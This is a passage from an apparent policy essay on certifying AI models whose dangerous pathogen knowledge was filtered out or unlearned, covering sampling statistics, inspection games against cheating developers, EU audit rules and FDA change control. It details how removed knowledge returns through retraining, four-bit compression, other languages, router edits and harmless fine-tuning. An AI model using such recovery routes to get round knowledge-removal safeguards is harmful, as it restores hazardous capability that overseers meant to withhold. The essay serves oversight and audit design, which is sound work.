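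The formula also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the check wrongly fails 5% of clean models. Even if all the developer's models are clean, the chance that all 29 checked models pass is only 0.95^29, or about 23%. The certifier therefore needs a second, more careful test to tell false alarms from real failures. She must retest surprising passes as readily as surprising failures, or the retesting will favour the developer.

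### Models that share a fault

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if one result doesn't affect the chances of the next. This assumption can easily fail for models from the same pipeline.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the filter lacks the names of one virus, and that this gap would make every model in the family bad. The certifier tests 59 of the models with a check whose sensitivity is 0.5. If the check misses bad models for reasons specific to each one, she will probably discover the gap quickly, because five bad models would all pass only 3% of the time. But if it misses them for a shared reason, such as a habit of refusing inherited from the same base model, either all 59 will fail or all 59 will pass. In that case, if the gap exists, she has a 50% chance of missing it, not the 5% that the formula gives.

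Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Survey statisticians allow for partial overlap by converting the sample into an equivalent number of independent results:

effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of models tested per family, and ρ measures how similar results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the certifier tests ten models from each of six families and ρ is 0.5, her 60 results are worth about 11 independent ones. With a perfect check, 60 independent results would rule out a failure rate of 5% or more, while 11 would rule out only one of 25% or more.

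Nobody appears to have measured ρ for knowledge removal. Song and colleagues found that models made with the same unlearning method could differ widely, so ρ may be well below 1 when settings vary. Until someone measures it, a certifier would be wise to test one model from each of many families before testing more from any one family. The certifier could also treat one model's failure as evidence against the rest of its family.

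### Eight releases a year

Suppose a developer releases eight models a year and one is bad. If the certifier picks k of them at random and her check is perfect, she finds the bad one with probability k/8. Testing seven gives her an 87.5% chance, so she has to test all eight to reach 95%.

The earlier formula gives a stranger answer. One bad model in eight makes p 12.5%, which calls for 23 tests of a population of eight. The formula assumes a population so large that removing one item barely changes the rest. For smaller populations she must count the possible samples exactly:

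| Models | Bad models | Tests for at least a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 16 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| Very many | 10% | 29 |

Sampling saves a lot of work only when there are many models. The certifier should test every major release but can sample derived versions, which may number in the hundreds. She can also sample topics within a model.

Even if she tests all eight releases, one check on each with a sensitivity of 0.7 has only a 70% chance of finding the bad one. She can do better by giving each release several checks that fail for unrelated reasons, such as written questions and a relearning test. If each check has a sensitivity of 0.7, the chance that k checks all miss a bad model is 0.3^k, which is the detection risk in the auditors' formula. In the earlier example, a developer with good controls was allowed a detection risk of 10%, so its model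 would need two such checks, which leave a risk of 9%. A developer with no credit for its controls was allowed only 2.5%. Three checks would leave 2.7%, so its model would need four, which leave under 1%.

The process audit mainly affects how thoroughly the certifier tests each major release. If she also skipped testing releases with good records, she would again be sampling seven out of eight, or fewer.

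A certifier has more choice with derived versions. If there are 100 customer versions, she could test every one whose training data included biology and a random sample of the rest. She should work out the sample size for each group separately, because 25 clean results from versions trained on insurance claims are almost no evidence about versions trained on laboratory notes. She could group topics the same way, testing every pathogen that could cause a pandemic in every release and a new random sample of the others each time.

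### Average leakage and the worst case

If the certifier asks a model 1,000 random questions and gets ten dangerous answers, she can estimate that it would give dangerous answers to about 1% of similar questions. But two models with the same rate can pose very different dangers. If the questions cover a hundred viruses equally, one model might reveal scattered minor facts across all of them, while another reveals the complete procedure for one virus and nothing about the rest. Both could score 1%, but only the second could guide someone through the work.

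Random questions can also miss the leak. If only one question in 10,000 draws out a crucial step, the chance that 1,000 random questions all miss it is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. If the model gives no dangerous answers to those 1,000, the certifier can be 95% confident that it leaks on less than about 0.3% of such questions, which still allows almost 3,000 leaks in a million answers.

She could search for the worst case by asking biologists which step a would-be attacker most needs, trying many ways of asking for it, and following up any answer that comes close. This is much more likely to find a concentrated leak than random questioning is. But because she chose the questions for their promise, the share that succeed no longer estimates the average. Nor can she attach a confidence level to a failed search, which shows only that these experts did not find a leak with this much effort.

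A certificate should report the random sample and the search separately because they serve different needs. It could give the sample result as a rate with an upper limit, and list who did the search, how long they spent, and what access they had to the model.

### Rates that follow the record

Testing every derived version forever would be wasteful if none ever failed. Factories face the same problem with long production runs. In 1943, Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories published a continuous sampling plan in which an inspector checks every item until a set number in a row have passed, then checks only a random fraction. If an item fails, the inspector goes back to checking them all. Dodge later applied the idea to whole batches, a method called skip-lot sampling.

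Suppose a certifier tests every derived version until ten in a row pass, then tests each new one with a probability of one in four. If i is the length of the required clean run, f the fraction tested afterwards and p the share of bad models, the long-run share she tests is

f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i]

With a perfect check and failures that occur at random, the plan works out as follows:

| Share of versions that are bad | Share tested | Bad and untested, as a share of all versions |
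|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 36% | 3.2% |
| 15% | 63% | 5.6% |
| 25% | 86% | 3.6% |

The last column peaks at about 5.6%, because a worse developer fails more often and the certifier then tests it more. The certifier doesn't need to know the failure rate in advance, since the rule adjusts to it.

The plan would be too slow for major releases. At eight releases a year, ten clean results take 15 months, and the pipeline will probably have changed by then. The switching rules in the 1999 edition of ISO 2859-1, an international standard for sampling inspection, would also be too slow. They tighten inspection when two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, and return it to normal after five in a row pass. A certifier of pathogen models couldn't wait for a second failure before tightening its tests.

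The plan also assumes that the developer doesn't adapt to it. Suppose a developer behaves well for ten versions, then stops protecting against residual knowledge because it knows the certifier now tests only a quarter of versions. On average, three bad versions get through before the certifier catches a fourth, and then the cycle starts again. Three of every 14 versions, or 21%, would be bad and untested, almost four times the worst figure in the table.

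### Developers who plan around the inspector

Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game. In *Inspection Games* (2002), a chapter in the *Handbook of Game Theory*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir review games in which an inspector with limited resources checks a party that may break the rules when it expects to profit. Many of the examples come from arms control.

In a simple version, the developer can do the full removal or skip part of it. Skipping gains it g if nobody notices and costs it L if the certifier finds out. If she inspects each release with probability q, the developer's expected profit from cheating is

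(1 − qs)g − qsL

Cheating doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which requires

q ≥ g / [s(g + L)]

With a gain of $10 million, a loss of $40 million and a perfect check, she would have to inspect at least 20% of releases. With a sensitivity of 0.5, she would have to inspect at least 40%. With a sensitivity of only 0.1, the required rate would be 200%, so even inspecting every release would not deter the developer. She would need a better check or a heavier penalty.

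The inspector has to choose releases at random, because if the developer knows she will test the spring release and not the autumn one, it can cheat in the autumn. In the game's equilibrium, the developer also chooses at random whether to cheat. But the inspector can gain by publicly committing to a high enough testing rate. The developer then knows that it can't expect to gain by cheating, though it doesn't know which releases she will test. Publishing the rate also lets others check that she keeps to it.

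The certifier's past choices can also give information away. Melvin Dresher studied a version of this problem in 1962, in which the inspector has fewer inspections than there are opportunities to cheat. If a developer knows the certifier can afford only three visits a year and has had all three by August, it knows it won't be inspected again until January. She could avoid this by making a fresh random draw each period to decide whether to inspect, and keeping enough money in reserve in case the draws call for an unusually large number of visits.

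Deterrence works only on deliberate cheating, because the prospect of an inspection won't lead a team to fix a filter gap it doesn't know about. Since the certifier tests every major release to catch honest mistakes, randomness is most useful in choosing which derived versions to check, which topics and kinds of test to use, and when to return after release.

The certifier can also check models in response to events. An outside researcher might publish a prompt that extracts a forbidden procedure, or an employee might report that somebody bypassed the filter. If another company's model fails and both companies bought the same biology collection, she should retest every model trained on that collection. Event-triggered checks focus effort where something seems wrong, but they depend on somebody noticing the problem. Whether they can replace random checks is now disputed in European medical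 device law.

### Europe's dispute over unannounced audits

The present European regulation reflects what went wrong with PIP's implants. Team-NB's *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026), from the association of European notified bodies, prints the current rules beside the changes that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 and the association's own alternative:

| | Current law | Commission's proposal | Team-NB's alternative |
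|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced audits | At random, at least once every five years | When safety data raise concerns or an authority asks; short notice also allowed | As often as the manufacturer's surveillance level requires, plus audits for cause |
| Testing samples of the product | Required | Optional | Optional, depending on the level |
| Routine audits | At least every 12 months | Every 12 months, or every 24 with a good record | Every 12 months, adapted to the level |
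| Renewing certificates | Full recertification at least every five years | Periodic review, with no general expiry date | Periodic review at least every three years |

Under the current law, the notified body must keep its plan for unannounced audits secret from the manufacturer and decide before it arrives how it will sample. It can take samples from the factory, the market or both. For the highest-risk devices, routine surveillance must also include, where appropriate, a comparison of the materials a company bought or made with the number of finished devices, a check that would have exposed PIP. The Commission would keep that comparison except for "well-established" devices with a simple design, a long history and no past safety issues, a category that would presumably not include breast implants.

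The Commission argues that a fixed frequency is set without regard to a manufacturer's record and sometimes leads to unnecessary checks. Its evidence is mostly about cost. The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025) estimates that an unannounced audit costs about €12,200 at a small company, €36,600 at a medium-sized one and €48,900 at a large one. With 20,555 certificate holders, that comes to €628 million over five years, or about €126 million a year. Halving the number of audits would save companies about €63 million a year, not counting their own staff time. The document's main text instead gives the total cost as €200 million, which matches the five-year figure for medium-sized companies alone.

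The halving is an assumption, one of three scenarios in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the audits remain. More importantly, the calculation leaves out the defects that the abandoned audits would have found, so nobody can judge whether €63 million justifies dropping them. That amount is less than 0.04% of a European market that the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) values at about €170 billion a year.

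Device makers support the change. The trade association MedTech Europe argues in *MDR/IVDR simplification proposal provides a more proportionate approach to life cycle oversight* (2026) that notified bodies would keep the power to audit unannounced and could concentrate their experts where problems exist. It adds that reports of serious incidents have risen by over 20% under the present regulations, while corrective actions have risen by only 1%. These figures may be a fair criticism of the reporting rules, but they are hardly evidence about audits, because auditors look for problems that nobody has reported.

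The certifiers object, warning of a "cumulative and systematic reduction of preventive regulatory safeguards" (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR, IVDR revision*). They fear that oversight would become mainly reactive and weaker than under the older directives, which were in force during the PIP fraud. Françoise Schlemmer, Team-NB's director, says that notified bodies' work costs less than 0.3% of the device market and that correcting defects afterwards is expensive.

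The certifiers also have money at stake. Schlemmer told Al-Faruque that notified bodies had doubled their number of auditors and may now have too many, and that some smaller bodies could go bankrupt. But the European consumer organisation BEUC shares their objection. Its *Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) recommends allowing unannounced audits without a specific cause.

Team-NB's alternative resembles Dodge's plan. Every manufacturer would start at an enhanced level of surveillance and could move down to a medium level after three years without a serious problem, and to a reduced level after six. A serious incident, a recurrent fault or credible information from a patient or employee could send it straight back up. Random audits would continue at every level. But the text leaves their frequency to later rules, so the reduced level could be strict or involve almost no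 checking.

On the evidence so far, the certifiers have the better argument about random audits. A manufacturer that supplies much of the safety data can influence whether those data raise concerns, and PIP's reported rupture rate looked normal for years. If a company can hide the warning signs, an audit that depends on them gives it little reason to comply. The Commission could save the same €63 million by making random audits half as frequent for every company. Each company would still face some chance of an audit, but this would also weaken deterrence. If an audit always detects cheating, the penalty must be at least four times the gain to make a year of cheating unprofitable with one random audit in five years, and at least nine times with one in ten years.

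The existing minimum is lenient. If a notified body picks one random date in each five-year period, a company that starts cheating will go almost three years, on average, before the next unannounced visit. Many AI models would be obsolete by then, so a certifier of knowledge removal would need to make random checks at least several times a year.

The proposal is not yet law. According to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* (2026), national governments supported its aims in June 2026 but needed more work to agree on a common position. The European Parliament's public health committee adopted its own position on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants simpler procedures without lower safety standards, and wants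 notified bodies to make more use of earlier audits. Its account doesn't mention unannounced audits. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December and could then begin negotiating the final text with the governments. Until they agree, the five-year minimum remains in force.

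## When a certified pipeline must be validated again

A certifier's evidence about the process describes the pipeline as it was when she audited it, however often she spot-checks models. Developers usually change a pipeline before long. The next version of the pathogen model may be ten times larger, cover twenty more languages or use a new filter. Revalidation means repeating some or all of process validation after a change or after a set time. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that audit findings lapse when their assumptions fail. Under that rule, someone has to decide which changes matter, and the decision depends on what researchers have measured about each change.

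### Larger models

The fullest evidence on size comes from Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to produce models that knew little medicine but plenty of biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared three ways of filtering with no filtering at all:

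- Document filtering drops every page that a classifier judges to be medical.
- Loss masking keeps the page, and the model reads its medical tokens but never trains on predicting them.
- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it.

They expressed the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the computing used to train a filtered model divided by the computing an unfiltered model needs to reach the same prediction error on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering. The largest model with token removal therefore predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores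 outside biology and medicine stayed about the same.

A 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't mean an attacker needs 7,000 times as much effort to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford measured that effort separately, by retraining the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model's prediction error. They included RMU, which unlearns by scrambling a model's internal activity on unwanted text. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. As a share of the original training, the retraining needed to undo each method shrank as the models grew, and it shrank fastest for RMU.

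The effect of model size therefore depends on both the method and the measurement. Developers who use token removal have some reason to expect a larger model to start out further behind an unfiltered one, while those who use RMU should expect its protection to weaken with size, even if the model still answers questions about the removed knowledge badly.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical experiment on models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters and added a method of their own. It filters out medical documents and also, once every 50 training steps, uses gradient ascent to push the model away from the most medical of them. They counted the tokens of medical papers needed to bring each model to the unfiltered model's prediction error. The shares in this table assume 20 training tokens per parameter, which is roughly what they used:

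| Method | Tokens to undo, 113 million parameters | Tokens to undo, 1.03 billion | Share of training tokens, smaller model | Share, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 | 0.006% | 0.0005% |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 | 0.008% | 0.0007% |
| Token removal | 160,000 | 230,000 | 0.007% | 0.001% |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 | 0.017% | 0.010% |

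The absolute numbers matter more to an attacker, who has to find the papers. They rose for two methods and fell for the other two, and all of them are small. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a short novel. Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for their largest models and trained each model only once, so the last step of the trend is less certain than the rest.

These numbers look hard to reconcile with the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, which withstood retraining on 305 million tokens of biology papers, but the two teams used different tests of whether the knowledge had returned. A model can probably learn to predict the wording of medical papers long before it can answer questions about their contents. A certificate that states how much retraining a model withstood must therefore name the test, and a developer can compare two models only if it used the same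 test on both.

Ordinary questioning may not reveal the weakening. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) taught models of different sizes from the open Qwen2.5 family facts about invented authors, then applied two unlearning methods. They knew of no earlier systematic study of model size and unlearning. Before unlearning, the larger models reproduced the answers more accurately. Afterwards, forgetting scores were similar at every size, and the larger models kept more of their other abilities. A certifier who saw only the forgetting scores would conclude that size doesn't matter, but the team didn't test how quickly the answers came back.

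Nobody has published measurements of this kind near the frontier. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model Rathi and Radford trained took about 4 × 10^20 operations. Illinois's audit law starts at 10^26, about 250,000 times as many. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Until someone runs those tests, validating a pipeline on small models does not validate it for a frontier model, regardless of the direction of the small-model trend.

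### New data, new languages and a new filter

A filter that works on one kind of text may work less well on another. Rathi and Radford scored their token classifier on how many medical tokens it catches and how many of the tokens it flags are medical, combined into one number where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.894 on educational web pages and 0.856 on a mixture made up mostly of academic papers. The gap is modest, but when they corrupted labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made an accurate filter much less effective. Real errors aren't random, and a classifier that wasn't trained on a certain kind of laboratory protocol may miss every protocol of that kind.

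A developer can compensate for a weaker classifier by flagging more text. In one set of experiments, this kept medical knowledge low, and larger models still learned most of the other material from the remaining text, though the heaviest filtering reduced their general ability somewhat. The same experiments tested classifiers trained on cheaper labels, which marked whole sentences or documents instead of single tokens. These classifiers produced only slightly worse filters, but the gap widened as the models grew. A developer that compares its old and new filters only on small models could therefore approve a replacement that does noticeably worse on a large one.

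Labels may become harder to get. The models that labelled the medical text were far more capable than the models being trained, but a frontier developer has no stronger model to label its data.

New languages in the training data are another difficulty, because a model can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, trained on English pages with occasional scraps of French, and users could still get some basic French out of it. A few translated paragraphs inside harmless documents might similarly teach a model hazardous knowledge.

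The published research on languages concerns unlearning. According to *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), methods that make a model forget in English typically have limited effect in other languages. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that how well forgetting transfers between languages depends on how closely they are related, whether they share a script, and how much of the training data is in each. In its experiments, steering the model's internal activity restored much of the knowledge across languages without retraining, so the knowledge had been suppressed rather than erased in every language.

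*Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) looked for facts that a model no longer gave in one language but still gave in languages left out of the unlearning. Its persistence score, which is zero if nothing survives, ranged from 0.05 to 0.20 depending on the starting language and the amount removed. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) reports that after English-only unlearning, a model may answer in a different language from the question. An automatic grader that expects a Korean answer could then mark a correct English one as wrong, and the model would pass the check even though it still gave the fact.

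No comparable study of filtering appears to exist. An auditor can still measure part of the risk by adding known virology papers in the new language to the filter's input.

Commercial pressure may also lead a developer to change its training data. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Given enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of five filtered versions. The team estimates that training on the full archive might overtake training on one standard filtered version at around 10^30 operations. The study tested quality filters, which drop repetitive, badly written or non-English pages, and measured general prediction error, so it doesn't show whether removing hazardous text works or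 how it affects a model's performance. But a developer that acted on the result would stop dropping those pages, and some hazardous text may have been missing from earlier models only because the quality filters happened to exclude it.

### A setting that changes durability

Some changes that affect knowledge removal would never appear on a list of safety features. For example, training software keeps running averages of its past adjustments and uses them to set the next one. Glarou and Jaggi compared sharing these averages between ordinary training and the gradient-ascent steps with keeping them separate. In a model of 224 million parameters, sharing raised the prediction error on medical text about three times as much as keeping them separate did. The model with shared averages would therefore have done better on an outcome check without retraining. But undoing its removal took only 2.5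 times as many tokens as undoing plain filtering, compared with 3.4 times for the model with separate averages. Sharing also did far more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

This was a single retraining run on a small model. Together with the wide variation that Song and colleagues found within one unlearning method, it suggests that a certificate should cover the exact settings file, not only the method's name.

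### A new architecture

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. An unlearning method developed on an ordinary model could behave differently on these models. It might train the router to avoid the sub-networks that hold the knowledge without removing the knowledge itself. Someone with the weights could then recover it by changing the router.

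Researchers have begun to design knowledge-removal methods for mixture-of-experts models. *GRIP* (2026) constrains the router during unlearning. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into sub-networks that the developer can remove, and compares this with nine existing unlearning methods. But no study appears to have trained an ordinary model and a mixture of experts on the same filtered data to test whether both lack the removed knowledge to the same degree, so a certifier has no basis for applying a result from one to the other.

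### Compression

Compression can undo unlearning, as it did with the Harry Potter material in Fan and colleagues' experiment. *QUAIL* (2026) explains the mechanism. The software divides the range of possible values into steps of width Δ and rounds each parameter to a step. If unlearning moved a parameter by much less than Δ, the old and new values usually round to the same number. When parameters fall at random within the steps, a shift of size δ changes the rounded value with a probability of about

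δ / Δ

*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that unlearning in a model of 8 billion parameters shifts each parameter by around 10^−6, while a common four-bit format has steps of about 8.4 × 10^−4. Each shift then has about a 0.12% chance of changing the parameter's rounded value, so rounding would erase the change in almost every parameter. In the paper's tests, four-bit compression brought forgotten knowledge back with every gradient-based unlearning method. The paper proposes concentrating an update of the same overall size in fewer parameters. If only 1% of them change, each can move ten times as far.

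Other unlearning methods may keep knowledge removed after quantization. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of removed knowledge at eight or four bits, including on WMDP, though four-bit compression reduced some of the model's general ability. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports less recovery. Each paper tests its own method, so a certifier should want an independent replication before relying on either.

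Filtering doesn't depend on a small edit to the weights that rounding could erase, so compression should affect filtered models much less. This is an inference from the mechanism, and nobody appears to have tested it.

### Further training and search tools

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that further training, such as a customer's training on its own documents, tends to bring back unlearned content even when the new data are harmless and don't contain it. The paper argues that similar sentence structure is a hidden cause. In *BLUR* (2025), every harmless dataset had some effect, and the effect was larger when the data overlapped more with the removed material. A certifier therefore can't clear a customer's dataset just by confirming that it contains no biology.

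Researchers testing their own methods have again reported counter-examples. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that RMU's forgetting decayed rapidly during further training, while forgetting under its own method stayed steady. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) likewise reports no relearning from harmless data.

Filtered models did better in the Wikipedia test by O'Brien and colleagues, but that result may not extend to every kind of filtering. *No Safe Dose* (2026) filtered unsafe pictures out of the training data of image generators, then trained the generators further only on safe ones. The generator with the cleanest training data went from producing unsafe output 16.6% of the time to 25.3%, a larger increase than in generators that had seen some unsafe pictures. Producing unsafe images is more like a broad tendency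 than like knowing a scientific fact, so the Wikipedia result is the better guide for pathogen knowledge, though it comes from one size of model and one harmless dataset.

Adding a search tool doesn't change a filtered model's parameters, but the tool could supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this weakness by putting the right abstract in the prompt, so their result doesn't show how often a working search tool would find it. The developer could keep its certificate for the model but would need a new test before making any claim about the model with search.

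### How regulators grade a change

Drug makers change their processes all the time, and the FDA sorts the changes by how likely they are to harm the product:

| Grade | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Get approval before selling the changed product | A new chemical synthesis that may alter the impurities |
| Moderate | Notify the FDA, and usually wait 30 days | Finishing at a different scale with different equipment |
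| Minor | Describe the change in the next annual report | Removing a colouring |

When a company makes several related changes at once, the FDA recommends following the strictest grade that applies to any of them.

The FDA's 1995 guidance on scaling up ordinary tablets and capsules lets a company make batches up to ten times as large as the one it used in its key studies, provided it mentions the change in its annual report. For larger batches, the company has to notify the agency and supply extra data on how the product dissolves and how well it keeps. The company measures the factor of ten from the batch it studied, so it can't reach a hundredfold increase through a series of steps that each look minor.

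ICH Q12, an international guideline adopted in 2019, lets a company and its regulator agree in advance on the "established conditions", the parts of the process that assure quality. The company needs to report a change only if it affects one of these. A company that understands its process well can argue for a shorter list. It can also submit a protocol for a future change, with the tests it will run and the results it must achieve. If the regulator approves the protocol and the results meet its criteria, the change gets a lighter review.

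American law has allowed something similar for medical devices since 2022. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker of an AI device, such as software that reads chest scans, describes the updates it intends to make, how it will retrain and test the software, and what risks the updates might bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application, though other updates may still need one.

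A developer could file such a plan for the pathogen model, with pass marks fixed beforehand, to cover changes such as more English text from approved suppliers. Under the device rules, the maker of a scan reader tests its own updates. The rule for the pathogen model would need to be stricter, with the certifier keeping the test material herself.

### Valsartan

All these rules depend on somebody recognising what a change might do. In November 2011, the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical approved a new process for making the blood-pressure drug valsartan, to increase yield and lower costs. The process used the solvent dimethylformamide and destroyed a leftover reagent with nitrite. Traces of dimethylamine in the solvent could react with the nitrite to form NDMA, a probable human carcinogen.

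Chemists did not expect NDMA as an impurity, so routine tests did not check for it, and the drug met its specification for years. In June 2018 a customer reported an unexplained peak in a laboratory analysis. The peak turned out to be NDMA, and recalls began worldwide the next month. The FDA estimated one extra case of cancer for every 8,000 people who took the highest dose of the affected drug daily for four years.

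The FDA acknowledged that manufacturers wouldn't have been testing for NDMA, so an inspector would have found nothing about it in their records. But the FDA faulted Zhejiang Huahai for approving the change without asking whether the new chemistry could create such impurities and whether it needed new tests. The company replied that predicting this went beyond current industry practice. The FDA's position is more persuasive, because the written process included all the ingredients of the reaction. The company had also blamed a single process, but the FDA then found NDMA in batches made by another process.

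For the pathogen model, the equivalent would be a developer replacing an expensive filter with cheaper unlearning and still passing the same bank of questions. Those questions may have been adequate for a filtered model, which has little hidden knowledge. They would miss suppressed knowledge, a failure the old pipeline rarely produced. After each change, the certifier should list the new ways the model could fail and choose tests for them before repeating the old ones.

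### A proposed schedule of changes

This table is a proposal derived from the studies and drug rules above, and no regulator has adopted it. It assumes that the pathogen model has 7 billion parameters and already holds a certificate. For a minor change, the developer would keep a record for the certifier's annual review. For a moderate one, it would send her the evidence and wait 30 days. A major change would need her approval before release.

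| Change | Grade | Evidence required | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, up to ten times the training computation | Moderate | Written questions and a relearning test, compared with results at two smaller sizes | Rathi and Radford; FDA scale-up rule |
| Larger than that | Major | The same, plus a fully tested model of intermediate size | No frontier measurements |
| New source of English text | Moderate | Share of planted papers of that kind that the filter catches; a sample of what it let through | Rathi and Radford |
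| New language | Major | Planted papers and test questions in that language | *Knowledge Beyond Language*, on unlearning only |
| New filter classifier or threshold | Major | Both filters tried on the same planted papers; models of two sizes trained with each | Rathi and Radford |
| New architecture | Major | Complete validation | No evidence found |
| Compression of a filtered model | Minor | Questions put to the compressed version | Inference |
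| Compression of an unlearned model | Major | Questions and a relearning test on the compressed version | *Forgetting That Sticks* |
| Further training of a filtered model on unrelated text | Minor | A record of the data; random spot-checks | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Further training of an unlearned model on any text | Major | All outcome checks repeated afterwards | *BLUR* |
| Further training of any model on biology | Major | An audit of the new data; all outcome checks repeated | O'Brien and colleagues |
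| Added search tool | Major, for the whole system | Tests with the tool switched on; no new audit of the filter | O'Brien and colleagues |

The factor of ten is borrowed from tablets, and no measurements on models support that specific number. It should at least apply to computation, not parameters. If the developer increases its training data in proportion to the model, going from 7 to 20 billion parameters takes about eight times the computation, but going from 7 to 70 billion takes a hundred times. As with tablets, a new model should always be compared with the one the certifier validated, not with the latest release.

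The certifier would test every major release anyway, so the grade mostly determines how much she still relies on the old process evidence. She might raise the pipeline's control risk from 0.25 to 0.5 after a moderate change, or to 1 after a major one, and keep it there until the developer supplies the new evidence. A developer that can't wait for revalidation could still release a model if the certifier's checks are sensitive enough to offset the higher control risk.

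Most new flagship models would involve at least one major change, and often several, so developers will object that they would be revalidating almost continuously. For flagship models they are probably right, because no one knows much about how to carry results over from one model to the next. Developers would save work on the many compressed and customised versions of a filtered model, and would save more if further studies justified moving some changes to a lower grade.

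An unchanged pipeline also needs new evidence after a while, because methods for restoring removed knowledge keep improving. A model that resists the best retraining methods of 2026 may fail against those of 2028, even if its weights have not changed. The certifier could repeat the relearning test every year on the stored copy of the weights, using methods published since the last test.

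## What to do when a certified model fails a check

Sooner or later a certified model will fail a repeat test or a random spot-check. The certifier has to act before she knows whether the model holds dangerous knowledge or something went wrong with the test.

The invented figures used earlier give a first estimate. Suppose 10% of a pipeline's models hold residual knowledge, and a check fails 70% of those models and, by mistake, 5% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, 70 bad ones and 45 clean ones fail, so about 61% of failures are real. The share changes a lot with the starting risk:

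| Risk before the check | Share of failures that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 3.4% | 33% |
| 1% | 12% |

The 3.4% row describes a model that has already passed one such test, as certified models normally have. A developer with a good pipeline can therefore correctly argue that most failures of its certified models are false alarms. But a failure still raises the risk from 3.4% to 33%, which is worrying when the knowledge concerns a pandemic pathogen.

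To find out whether a failure is real, the certifier has to look for its cause. There are four main possibilities:

| Cause | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty test | The question gave away the answer, or the tester left a search tool on | The saved transcript shows the clue or the tool's output |
| A fault in one training run | A team added an unfiltered biology collection | The training data include papers that the filter drops when the auditor reruns it |
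| A fault in the pipeline | The filter's list omits an older name for a virus | The filter lets the relevant papers through again, and sister models fail too |
| Inference from permitted data | The model worked out a laboratory step from general biology | Nobody can find the step in the training data |

It is hardest to show that the model inferred the removed knowledge from permitted material. A search of the training data can miss a paraphrase or a translation, so failing to find the knowledge there doesn't prove that the model inferred it. The nearest parallel in drug manufacturing is the valsartan case, where permitted ingredients reacted to form a contaminant nobody had added.

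### How drug laboratories investigate a failed test

Drug makers have a detailed procedure for failed tests. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) is non-binding guidance on chemical tests. For example, if a tablet should contain 90% to 110% of the amount on its label and a laboratory measures 89.5%, the result is out of specification.

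The investigation starts in the laboratory. The analyst keeps the solutions she tested and reports the result to her supervisor, who should not assume a cause in advance. He goes over the method with her and checks the raw data, calculations, instruments and reference materials. If he suspects a brief instrument fault, he can run the same solution again. The laboratory may discard the result only if it documents an error that could reasonably have caused it, and it must keep the original data. The FDA expects such errors to be rare, and treats frequent ones as a sign of poor training, badly maintained equipment or careless work.

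If no laboratory error explains the result, the company's quality unit begins a full investigation. It reviews the production records, brings in every department and site that might be involved, looks for earlier cases of the same problem, and considers what the result means for batches already on sale. It may order two kinds of further test:

- A retest uses more of the original sample. A second analyst, at least as experienced as the first, should often do it. The company must set the maximum number of retests in advance and can't change it after seeing the results.
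- A resample uses new material from the batch. If the evidence shows that the first sample was unrepresentative, the company may need one.

If the investigation confirms the result, the company rejects the batch. If it neither confirms the result nor finds a cause, the quality unit must still fully consider the failure when deciding whether to release the batch. In the FDA's example, seven retests after the 89.5% result all fall between 98.8% and 99.1%, the production records show nothing unusual, and the process has a good history. The company might reasonably release the batch, though the FDA tells it to err on the side of caution.

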